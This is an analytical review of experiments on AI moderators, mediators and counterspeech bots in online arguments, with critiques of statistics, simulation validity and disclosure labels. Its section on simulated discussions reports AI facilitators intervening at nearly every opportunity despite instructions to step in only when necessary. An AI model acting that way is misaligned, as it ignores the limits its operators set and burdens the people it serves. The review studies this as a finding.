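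Participants noticed the new arguments but did not feel that the discussion was open to a wider range of views. In the second experiment, they also thought people had less chance to take part, whichever label the bot carried. With three of the four labels, they rated the discussion as significantly less representative. In the first experiment, the bot had no effect on the perceived chance to take part and a weaker effect on perceived representativeness. The bot did not actually change how evenly people contributed. Vuk and colleagues suggest that it took up attention in a discussion that many already found too short, and that its suggestions did not always fit the conversation. The list also left out fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt ignored.

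These experiments measured the breadth of a discussion but not its hostility, and the researchers chose healthcare AI as a topic partly because people were still open to unfamiliar arguments about it. In Dana's thread, a bot could point out that nobody has mentioned deliveries or disabled parking. That might give people something better to argue about, but it would not answer the insult. Broadening a discussion can also conflict with tolerance. A bot that raised any missing opinion could have suggested denying foreigners a vote before Ines did, unless its list of opinions excluded that one.

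### Telling people that the bot is an AI

To be honest with its users, a forum has to label such a bot as AI, and Vuk and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about the use of AI. They found that labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments people made. Calling the bot a moderator significantly increased its effect only when the label did not mention AI.

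This null result is less reassuring than the paper's title, which states that the bot works "even when transparently disclosed as AI". The labelled moderator did work better than no bot, which is the most useful finding for a forum. But its estimated effect was about a third smaller than that of the unlabelled moderator, 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.23. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.04, so the label may remove none of the benefit or most of it.

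The topic may also have mattered, since people who have just discussed the merits of AI for ten minutes may react to an AI moderator differently from people arguing about a street. ArgumentBot also asked very little of participants. Being asked whether you have considered reliability is a different experience from being told by a machine that your comment was rude. Cho and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because they told every participant that the moderator might be human or a bot. Leaving the label off would avoid the question, but it would deceive users, as hidden AI accounts do.

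### Getting quiet people to contribute

Two later experiments also found that AI can change who speaks and what they mention. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had 221 students write in nine discussion threads over four days. Three threads had only human participants, and the other six also included AI agents. The share of participants who received no reply was 63% in the human-only threads, 27% with generic agents, and 21% with agents given the traits and writing style of particular kinds of Reddit user. The students' own comments also covered a wider range of ideas in the threads with agents.

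Newcomers who get no reply might well leave a forum, so this could be valuable. But the agents could reply to neglected posts themselves, so the students may not have paid each other any more attention. With only three threads of each kind, one unusually lively discussion could also account for much of the difference. In a separate simulation based on Reddit threads, the AI comments had an average toxicity score of about 0.03 on Detoxify, a different classifier from Perspective, compared with 0.11 for the human ones. Adding polite agents to a forum would therefore lower its average toxicity even if people behaved exactly as before, so anyone testing an AI moderator has to exclude its comments from the average.

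*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human facilitators in a setting without hostility. The study put 1,475 people into 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received different facts, and the best city looked worse than a rival until the group pooled them. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or an untrained human. The core instructions for both kinds of facilitator were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

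Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human facilitator and 2.9 more than those without help. This is probably because GPT-4o often called on people by name, doing so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those without help. But the GPT-4o groups did not make better decisions. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for those without help, and these differences were not statistically significant. Like Cho's moderators, the AI followed its prompt but did not produce the result people wanted.

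Calling on people can also backfire. In live sessions described in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), participants often complained that an AI facilitator was biased or focused on only one or two of them. A version trained to facilitate spoke about 25% less often, but groups did not rate their discussions as more productive. If Dana and Marek have both been rude and the moderator addresses only Dana, even a fair and specific comment will look like taking sides.

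### An AI mediator in a dispute over a refund

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer than the other experiments so far to putting a live moderator between two people who were angry with each other. In its scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

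Every seller was a person recruited through Prolific, and every buyer was GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI buyer because they wanted enough conflict to make mediation necessary, and many human buyers in an earlier version of the scenario had not shown anger. They assigned 59 sellers to no mediator, 55 to an AI mediator and 50 to a human mediator, also recruited through Prolific. Sellers learned only afterwards which of the other parties had been AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a mediator they know is AI.

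Both kinds of mediator received the same guidance. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if:

- the exchange became heated, with personal attacks or hostile language;
- the parties were stuck;
- they misunderstood each other;
- one of them demanded something the other could not possibly give;
- one of them asked for help.

The mediators did not need to speak at every turn, and had to consider how recently they had last spoken. The AI mediator used two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and if the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. On average, the AI stepped in 7.1 times per dispute and the humans 6.2 times.

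GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in each of the seller's messages by giving anger, fear, sadness, joy and other categories, including a neutral one, shares that added up to 1. The negative share fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it. For comparison, GPT-5 mini marked the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. The negative share did not fall significantly at those points or after the human mediators' messages. The positive share rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the difference between the three groups was not significant.

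The comparison with unmediated disputes is stronger than the one with human mediators, because the same model chose the moments in both. The human mediators chose their own moments, which may have been calmer or more hopeless. The measure of negative emotion, which includes anger, sadness and fear, is also weak. When people rated a sample of the messages, their scores agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (a correlation of 0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance.

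Calmer messages did not clearly lead to more settlements. Buyers or sellers walked away from 47.3% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% of those with no mediator and 58.0% of those with a human mediator. Chance could easily explain these differences. The 95% confidence interval for the AI mediator compared with no mediator runs from about 25 percentage points fewer walkaways to 11 points more, so the experiment was too small to rule out either a large benefit or some harm.

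The AI may have helped people find better deals, though. If the buyer cares most about the money and the seller about the review, both can get what matters to them. Hale and Gratch found that the AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the parties' priorities diverged. The effect was statistically significant for the seller's result but fell just short of significance for the two sides combined (p = 0.056). The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One of the AI's messages offered a choice between two complete packages of refund, return and revised reviews, while a human mediator wrote only that both sides would have to compromise.

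### Is a crowdworker a fair comparison?

Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their human mediators were novices, and that anyone planning to use AI in high-stakes disputes should test it against trained professionals. The humans had read half a page of instructions and had to think of a compromise while two strangers argued. GPT-5 could turn the whole exchange and both parties' stated priorities into a detailed proposal within seconds. That it outperformed novices does not show that it would outperform professional mediators.

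A professional mediator might not aim for the quick drop in anger that the AI achieved. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, since anger can reveal what a person cares about. By that standard, a seller whose messages quickly become less angry has not necessarily made progress, because he may have given up on being understood.

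For most online arguments, however, the realistic alternative to GPT-5 is no mediator at all, or a volunteer with no training in mediation, rather than a professional. Alsobay and colleagues found that meeting facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) did not include a human facilitator, because hardly anyone hires one for a five-minute discussion and because individual facilitators vary. The AI mediator's seven-point lead over no mediator in avoiding failed disputes is small and uncertain.

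The volunteer may also know the community better than a crowdworker does. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025), in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, argue that a mediator needs to know a community's culture and people as well as the subject of the dispute. The 14 Wikipedia editors they interviewed said that AI summaries of discussions often left out details that mattered to their community. On Dana's forum, a long-serving moderator might know that Marek insults everyone in the evening and apologises in the morning, or that Dana nearly lost the bakery last year. A stranger recruited for one dispute would not know these things, and neither would a model that sees only the thread. The comparison between GPT-5 and crowdworkers therefore leaves out knowledge of the community, which is the main thing a human moderator could contribute.

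Researchers who compared human and AI moderation in political discussion found only a small difference. Conference notes on snurb.info describe 40 half-hour online discussions about climate change in which both kinds of moderation led people to listen to each other somewhat more, and AI had a very slightly larger effect. Groups of more than 15 people quickly became less efficient.

### From a refund to a public thread

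The jersey dispute resembles an online quarrel in some ways. The parties are strangers who communicate in writing, each has attacked the other in public, and they want an apology, among other things. But they also have a reason to settle, since both can gain from a deal and the seller loses a cash bonus by walking away. Only one person can write at a time, nobody is watching, and neither party can leave or propose a final deal until they have exchanged eight messages.

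Neither Dana nor Marek can decide whether the high street closes, so they are not negotiating with each other, and the AI mediator's apparent strength, suggesting trades, is of little use. The mediator in the experiment could also see how much each side valued a refund or an apology, because the parties had stated their priorities beforehand. Forum users don't do this before they argue. And while the mediator drafts a compromise for the two of them, Ines and a dozen others can post replies that restart the quarrel.

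Dana would also risk a public defeat by backing down, which the seller didn't. A moderator could take Dana and Marek into a private chat, which would be closer to what Hale and Gratch tested. They would at least have something to exchange there, since Marek could take back "greedy idiot" if Dana deleted her reply. But the neighbours who had already read both comments would still be arguing in the thread.

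## Mediation tested on simulated users

When language models play the users, researchers can run the same argument twice and change only the mediator. They can't replay a quarrel between people, like Dana and Marek's, so experiments with people compare averages over many different conversations, which takes a lot of participants.

Simulation is also much cheaper. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) estimate in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* that each of their simulated discussions would have cost $9.31 with human participants and 25 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The cost falls to half a cent with small open models, which anyone can download and run on a consumer-grade computer. For all 1,800 discussions, the total is nearly $17,000 with human participants and less than $10 with small open models. Simulation also spares people from reading abuse, acting it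 out, or being harmed by a bot that makes arguments worse.

### Judging a flame war and steering it

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 1,834 Reddit posts from forums on games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sports and technology. Google's Gemini 2.5 rated from 0 to 10 how likely each post was to have a flame war, a long exchange of hostile messages, in its comments, and the researchers kept posts that scored 7 or more. Gemini then identified the two users who fought most in each thread, and the researchers extracted every branch in which both appeared, including other people's replies. This left 737 threads.

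Each model had two tasks. The first, judging, was to identify unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the conflict escalated. The second, steering, was to write a message that would calm the exchange. On Dana's forum, a good judgement would note that Marek's insult started the quarrel and that Dana's reply attacked his origins. A good steering message might acknowledge her fear for the bakery and ask both of them to return to discussing the road closure.

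For each thread, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each generated five to ten principles for scoring the answers, such as what a fair mediator should address. GPT-4.1 merged the three lists, and three trained annotators corrected the merged list. An AI judge, the small model LLaMA-3-8B, then used the principles to score each answer from 1 to 10.

The twelve models' average scores ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41, and two versions of Claude 4.5 tied for first. The open model Qwen3-8B (8.23) scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (8.21), which had helped to write the principles, although Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly outperform open ones. A high score shows only that another model rated the message highly. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 gave specific and fair advice but had difficulty making people more respectful.

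### A fall in toxicity without a baseline

Li and colleagues therefore also simulated how users would respond. They inserted the mediator's message into the thread and had another model write the users' next replies. They published results for the six open mediators.

| Mediator | Score from the AI judge | Toxicity of the simulated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.21 | 25.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.23 | 26.27 |
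| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.03 | 30.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.86 | 36.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 38.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.97 | 39.92 |

The three Qwen3 models did best both with the judge and in the simulation, so the two measures are at least broadly consistent. Li and colleagues report that mediation reduced toxicity and exclamation marks but hardly changed how argumentative the replies were. They measured toxicity by the rate of negative words, not by a Perspective score. They give no toxicity figure for the threads without a mediator, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

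A more serious flaw is that Li and colleagues compared the simulated replies with the original threads, which real people wrote. A model playing Marek may use fewer insults than Marek does, whether or not anyone mediates. To isolate the mediator's effect, they would also need to have the same model continue the thread without a mediator.

It is also unclear which model simulated the users, because the paper names Qwen3-4B in one place and LLaMA-3-8B in another. If it was Qwen3-4B, the mediator with the best result was the same model as the simulated users.

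In the only comparison with human mediators, Li and colleagues compared the style of the models' messages with that of messages trained annotators had written for an earlier data set. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read, while the humans asked more questions and more often addressed people as "you". Li and colleagues did not measure which messages calmed an argument.

### Running the same quarrel twice

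Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built the missing comparison into their simulator, COSMOS. COSMOS simulates 30 users, each with a profile of age, income, politics and other characteristics, along with five personality traits. One is a high-income, 30-year-old Republican man who is very disagreeable and very neurotic. The researchers drew the characteristics from a US social survey and the personalities from a collection of Reddit users.

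At each of 50 steps, every user either writes a post on a random topic, from food to abortion, or replies to a recent message. The text comes from a version of the open model SOLAR-10B without the usual restrictions on offensive language.

Each thread is simulated twice, once without moderation and once with it. In the moderated version, a user who writes something with a Perspective score above 0.6 receives a moderation message. The message is added to that user's memory, so the prompt includes it whenever the user writes again. Both versions use the same random seed, so identical prompts produce identical text, and the threads differ only after moderation has changed something. The change can then spread to users who have never been moderated. In one published example, a moderated user writes a milder reply, and a second, unmoderated user answers more mildly too.

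The researchers first had to make the users toxic enough to need moderating. They tried three prompts:

- When the prompt did not mention toxicity, 0.03% of messages were toxic.
- When it said that toxic language was allowed, the share rose to 27.43%.
- When it told users to decide whether to be toxic on the basis of their personality and the context, the share was 8.12%.

The researchers chose the third because its spread of toxicity scores came closest to that of real Reddit comments. That was sensible, but it means they set the level of hostility in the simulation rather than discovering how hostile the users were.

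Fidone and colleagues then compared a standard notice, which said that the post broke the guidelines, with messages that a model wrote for the individual user. In different versions, the model chose its own tone, had to be empathetic, or had to be authoritative. Averaged over five runs, total toxicity fell by about 8% when the model chose its own tone, 3% with empathetic messages, and 2% with authoritative messages or the standard notice. They conclude that personalised moderation works better. But letting the model choose its own tone produced no change in one run, and the effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the other four.

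Banning users after their second toxic message cut total toxicity by roughly half, far more than mediation did, but it also removed 45% of all messages, including many harmless ones. The researchers added up the toxicity of every message, so deleting 45% of messages at random would have produced most of that reduction.

After moderation, the researchers prompted the simulated users to consider their "past moderation" when deciding whether to use toxic language, and this instruction may also have created some of the messages' effect. Dana would receive no such instruction, and she might ignore the message or resent it. The model that wrote the personalised messages also had access to each user's full profile, including income, sexual orientation and personality. Forums rarely have this information, and Dana might be alarmed by a moderator who did. However, when the moderated version of a message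 was badly formatted, the researchers replaced it with the unmoderated one, which would hide some of the benefit.

### Moderators that rarely stay silent

Simulations are better at exposing faults in the moderator. Tsirmpas and colleagues used six open models to simulate discussions, some of which included trolls instructed to provoke other users. An AI facilitator could write a message after every comment. It was told to step in only when necessary, but it did so at nearly every opportunity. Only Qwen-32B stepped in less often, probably because its simulated users were seldom toxic.

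Even so, facilitation lowered the participants' average toxicity score from 0.184 by 0.030 to 0.040, depending on the facilitator's instructions. A one-line request to keep the discussion civil worked almost as well as guidelines adapted from human facilitators. The same model played the users and the facilitator in each discussion, so the reduction may partly reflect the model's tendency to agree with its own output. The constant interruptions are more likely to carry over to real forums, because they are the facilitator's own behaviour. They also seem to reflect a general tendency of these models, since the simulated users still spoke 97% of the time when they could stay silent.

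A follow-up with real discussions supports this finding but complicates it. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed six-comment excerpts to ten social scientists and six open models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the humans usually preferred to leave the discussion alone. The models recommended stepping in much more often, mainly to praise or encourage people. Where humans and models disagreed most clearly, participants were simply telling stories about work or education, and the models recommended encouraging them.

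In a second test, the same models had to predict when the facilitator in the original discussion had spoken. Some predicted an intervention almost every time, while others hardly ever did. A much smaller classifier trained on past discussions was more consistent, but when it predicted an intervention, it was right at most 42% of the time. The problem is therefore poor timing as well as too much talking. *CC-Mediation* (2026) also reports accuracy below 33% for models choosing the right moment to intervene in cross-cultural conflicts, though training on examples improved it.

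Most of these open models date from 2024. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, as mediators in simulated disputes based on real public conflicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the parties. The researchers kept 40 disputes that the parties had failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator, and varied the parties' temper, culture and approach to conflict.

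Yun and colleagues measured how much each mediator reduced the disagreement that would have remained without it. If the parties would have reached an agreement score of 0.4 out of 1 by themselves and reach 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to full agreement. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap on average, and the worst, Qwen3-30B, closed 15.7%. Qwen3-30B and Solar-Pro-3 reacted fastest when agreement fell but had the two lowest overall results, which the researchers attribute to frequent interventions that achieved little.

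Mediators closed an average of 41% of the gap in commercial disputes, such as the quarrel over a basketball jersey, but only 22% in disputes over public policy, the category closest to Dana's road closure. Every mediator did worse when both parties were quick to react emotionally.

A forum can limit an AI mediator's interruptions by separating the decision to step in from the writing of the message, as Hale and Gratch did in the jersey dispute. It would still have to find a threshold for stepping in that suits its own users.

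### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Language models have difficulty simulating people who lose their temper. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes this mainly to their training as helpful assistants. In the discussions run by Tsirmpas and colleagues, simulated ordinary users ignored the trolls until the researchers added an instruction to respond to toxic comments. With that instruction, toxicity rose even when there were no trolls. A mediator that calms such users may only be returning them to the model's default politeness.

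Simulated users can also be more toxic than real ones. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compares models with the real people they imitate. About 5% of those people's replies were toxic. Without examples of a person's tweets, the models seldom wrote anything toxic, but with examples, most of them became more toxic than the person. Correcting the average level of toxicity is not enough, because the toxicity can still be distributed unrealistically. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a technology forum on the website Voat whose average toxicity was fairly close to the original, at 0.143 compared with 0.119. But its opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones and its comments were slightly less toxic, so a mediator tested there would encounter the worst hostility in the wrong place.

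Fidone and colleagues checked whether personality affected toxicity among their simulated users as it does in real life. Less agreeable users were more toxic in both cases, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (-0.32) than among real Reddit users (-0.18). The simulated personalities may therefore be exaggerated, which would make it easier to write a message that suits them. The researchers also found that about 7% of the messages were repetitive nonsense. They acknowledge that simulated responses to moderation still need to be compared with real ones, the comparison that matters most for their conclusion.

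The checks by Yun and colleagues are more thorough. When they told one simulated party to be more emotionally reactive than another, human readers identified the more reactive one 87% of the time. The AI judge's scores agreed closely with those of two experts (a correlation of 0.82). DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the parties, the judge and one of the mediators, but it ranked third as a mediator, so any advantage from this overlap was not enough to put it first. These results show that the simulated parties follow their instructions and that the judge can assess what they write, but not that a furious person would accept the same compromise.

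That requires comparing an intervention's effect on models with its effect on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* for an intervention that added news to people's feeds. News engagement increased in both the simulation and an earlier human study, by a similar amount relative to the quantity of news added. But the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The researchers also tested moving two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed, which raised news from 1% to 41% of the simulated users' actions. They had no human result to compare with this much larger effect.

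Moderation researchers could make a similar check using Twitter's prompts asking users to reconsider offensive replies. Real users sent most flagged replies unchanged, so a simulation in which most users apologised or softened their wording would be too optimistic. The researchers would also need to make sure the model was not just reproducing the published result from its training data. They could do this by using the simulation to predict the outcome of a new field experiment before it began.

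## Automated replies to hateful posts on X

Researchers have tested counterspeech, or public replies to hateful posts, in several field experiments on Twitter, now X. The recipients had just posted something hateful of their own accord and did not know they were in a study, unlike simulated users or paid volunteers. The researchers could also follow the recipients' accounts for weeks instead of relying on what people said they would do.

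Most of these experiments used messages the researchers had written in advance. A stock message takes almost no effort to send, but it doesn't address what the person said. Volunteers can write replies that do, but they have to read abuse for hours. A language model could write an individual reply to each post at any scale. For *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran what they believe was the first field experiment to test whether such replies change recipients' behaviour.

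### AI and stock replies to 2,664 users

In June and July 2024, the researchers searched X for posts containing words from a list, which ranged from racial slurs to neutral terms such as "muslim", and read the results to pick out the hateful ones. They kept only people who had written an original post, not a reply or a repost, and who had posted at least five times in the previous week. They assigned each person at random to one of five groups. The control group received no reply. People in the other four groups each received one public reply, either a stock message or one written by Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both kinds came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of consequences.

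The stock messages did not refer to the specific post. One empathy message asked the user to "imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love", and one warning said that "today's post could easily become tomorrow's regret". The researchers wrote five versions of each so that their accounts would not keep posting the same text.

The researchers prompted Llama-3 to write two or three short sentences as a social media user committed to countering hate speech. It first had to consider why the post was harmful, its context, and either how its targets would feel or what consequences its author might face. When one user complained that Muslims hate Christians, Llama-3 replied that the frustration was understandable but that it was unfair to generalise about a whole community. The researchers checked the tone of every reply. They also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in message quality.

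If a user had posted "go back where you came from" on X, a stock warning would have said that employers and relatives might read the post. An AI-generated warning would probably have added that such remarks encourage discrimination against immigrants.

The researchers tracked each account for two weeks. They recorded whether the author deleted the original post, and used a classifier to count hateful posts among up to 100 of the author's later posts. They also compared the average Perspective toxicity score of the author's posts before and after the reply.

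| Reply received | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The stock warnings had the best result on all three measures, and the AI messages had the two largest increases in toxicity.

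### Four significant results out of eighteen

A comparison with the control group shows whether a reply is better than silence, while a comparison between AI and stock messages shows only which of them is better. After adjusting for people's earlier behaviour and features of their accounts, Bär and colleagues found two significant differences from the control group:

- People who received AI empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.0345).
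- People who received stock warnings wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022).

They also found two significant differences between AI and stock messages:

- AI warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than stock warnings (p = 0.032).
- AI empathy led to a rise in toxicity 2.80 percentage points larger than stock empathy did (p = 0.048).

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the reply had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so on average about one in 20 tests of a reply with no effect will suggest by chance that it helped or did harm. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes (12 tests) and each kind of AI message with its stock counterpart on the same outcomes (six tests). If none of the replies had any effect, about one of these 18 tests would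 still be significant on average.

Chance alone would be expected to produce 0.9 significant results, and it would produce four or more only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent. But the tests overlap, and two of the four significant results depend on the same low number of hateful posts after stock warnings, compared once with the control group and once with the AI warnings. If the stock-warning group happened to contain people who were about to calm down anyway, both results would be false. Similarly, a few extra deletions in the control group would make every kind of reply look worse.

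The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common way to correct for multiple testing, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With 18 tests, the limit for the smallest is 0.05 divided by 18, or 0.0028. The limit for the second is twice that, for the third three times that, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

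Bär and colleagues published p-values that were not corrected for multiple testing. Four of the 18 are below 0.05, but correction lowers their significance limits to 0.0028, 0.0056, 0.0083 and 0.0111, and all four are well above these limits. The other 14 are not significant even without correction. None of the findings is therefore secure by itself, although a correction this strict can also hide small real effects.

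### Did the AI replies backfire?

The number of hateful posts provides no evidence that the AI replies were worse than doing nothing. People who received AI empathy wrote 0.89 fewer hateful posts than the control group, and those who received AI warnings wrote almost exactly as many as the control group. People who received AI warnings wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received stock warnings, but the AI warnings seem to have had no effect, while the stock warnings may have done a little good.

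The results for toxicity are similar. Toxicity rose most after AI empathy, but not significantly more than in the control group. The unadjusted gap between AI and stock empathy was 6.75 percentage points, but shrank to 2.80 when the researchers adjusted for people's behavior before the reply. Much of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from differences between the groups that existed before the replies.

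Deletions are the only outcome that suggests AI replies were worse than no reply. If the five groups were about the same size, roughly 38 people in the control group deleted their post, compared with 20 in the AI empathy group. But stock empathetic replies had almost the same result (p = 0.055), so AI is probably not the cause. Perhaps people leave a post up after a public appeal to their conscience because they don't want to seem to give in.

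The comparison between AI and stock warnings is fragile too. When Bär and colleagues ran a further analysis that allowed the effects to differ for subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, the difference in hateful posts between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant (p = 0.107). Premium subscribers reacted worse than other users to AI empathy, with more hateful posts (p = 0.012) and more toxicity (p = 0.024). This would be a serious problem if it were confirmed, since more people see their posts, but it comes from another round of tests on the same data.

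Besides mentioning the post, the AI warnings differed from the stock warnings in what they emphasized. The stock warnings mainly appealed to the user's own interests, such as job prospects and reputation. The AI warnings typically told the user first that the post was harmful or hateful, and then mentioned reputation. An accusation may provoke people more than advice does, whether a person or an AI writes it. Some users may also have had good reason to be annoyed, because the sample included posts that fall outside the United Nations' definition of hate speech. For example, Llama-3 replied to the political insult "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" by saying that the label disrespected the victims of the real Nazis.

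The experiment therefore supports the title's "may backfire" only as a caution. It gives no reason to expect that tailored AI replies reduce hate on X. It provides weak evidence that they do worse than a stock warning, and even weaker evidence that they do worse than no reply.

### Messages written by researchers

Two earlier experiments on Twitter show how much counterspeech can achieve when people, rather than AI, write the messages. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) replied to people who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets in the winter of 2020–21. Some received an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". Others received a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, or a funny picture of an animal with a caption asking them to stop tweeting.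 The analysis covered 1,350 people, including a control group, over four weeks.

People in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the original tweet, and they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect. Hangartner and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, which raised the p-value for deletions from 0.009 to 0.053 and for xenophobic tweets from 0.056 to 0.112. When they tested all the outcomes together, they found that empathy had some effect (p = 0.017). But the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the share that were xenophobic did not fall significantly, so the message may have made people tweet less without making them more tolerant.

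Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up with 2,102 people who had posted xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2021–22. They tested three ways of making someone consider the target's point of view:

- asking the author to imagine being, for example, an Asian American who reads the tweet;
- asking the author to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and explaining that the target must feel the same;
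- telling the author that an Asian American friend or colleague has received such tweets and that they hurt every time.

A fourth message only expressed disapproval of the language. Of the people who received one of the first three messages, 8.7% deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% in the control group. This difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.003 before and 0.012 after). Of those who received the disapproving message, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly different from the control group. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of posts by people who received one of the first three messages, compared with 0.6% in the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178).

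People who posted the tweets wrote 418 answers to the automated replies. Gennaro and colleagues classified 13 as apologetic and 225 as neutral. In the other 180, people repeated the xenophobic claim or attacked the account that had replied. A forum that judged its bot by these answers would conclude that it mostly fails, but it would miss that some people delete a post without admitting they were wrong.

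The larger effect on deletions that Hangartner and colleagues found narrowly missed significance after correction. The firmest result for messages written by people is therefore about four additional deletions for every 100 replies, and there is no firm evidence that people post less hate afterwards. That is a small effect for an AI to match, but Bär and colleagues did not find even that. Hangartner and colleagues had success with empathy but not with warnings, whereas in Bär and colleagues' experiment on X, stock warnings did best and empathy seemed to discourage deletion.

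Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile and that people there have less to fear from misbehaving. They think their study probably had enough statistical power, because its sample was larger than those in earlier studies. However, two experiments that each have only a few borderline results can contradict each other by chance.

The studies also used different messages. Hangartner and colleagues used a single sentence that named the group the post hurt, and Gennaro and colleagues used templates with a space for the group's name, so both were partly tailored to the post. The stock messages on X did not name a group and ran to several sentences, some of them generic ("Together, we can build a kinder world"). Nobody has directly compared a short template that names the group with a reply that a model writes from scratch. A forum could use a model only to fill in the group's name,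 which would leave the model much less room for error.

### Fewer likes for tweets against Ukrainian refugees

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result with AI, but on a different measure. In August and September 2023, the researchers used a classifier to find Polish tweets that spread hatred of Ukrainian refugees, and randomly assigned each tweet to receive a reply from GPT-4 or no reply. They had checked 23 articles from government bodies, newspapers and other sources, and for each reply the software added the three most relevant to the prompt so that GPT-4 could cite facts. Replies were limited to 200 characters and cost about five cents each.

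The researchers posted 753 replies and left 729 tweets unanswered. Six days after the last reply, they divided each tweet's new likes by its new views. Among original tweets with at least ten new views, those with a reply received 2.7 likes per 100 views, 23% fewer than the 3.5 received by those without one.

Likes measure how readers react to a tweet, not how its author behaves. If Dana's remark gets fewer likes, the neighbours who saw it may have found it less convincing or been more reluctant to support it in public. Dana may still post the same thing the next day, and Podolak and colleagues did not check whether the tweets' authors did so. Bär and colleagues tracked authors' behaviour but did not count likes, so a reply that did not change an author's behaviour might still have influenced readers. Losing likes could eventually change an author's behaviour by taking away approval, but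 only a longer experiment could show that.

The drop in likes per view doesn't seem to be due to an increase in views, which could have happened if the bot's reply drew attention to the tweet. The median number of new views was slightly lower with a reply (78) than without one (87.5).

The 23% figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from one of four comparisons. For original tweets with at least 100 new views, the reduction was only 8% and not significant. When the hateful tweet was itself a reply, the rate of likes rose by 8% in one comparison and fell by 16% in the other, and neither change was significant. The researchers suggest that few people read far enough into a thread to see a reply to a reply. The main result has a p-value of 0.027, but the pattern of results indicates that the researchers tested only for a reduction. A test that also allowed for an increase would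 give about 0.054.

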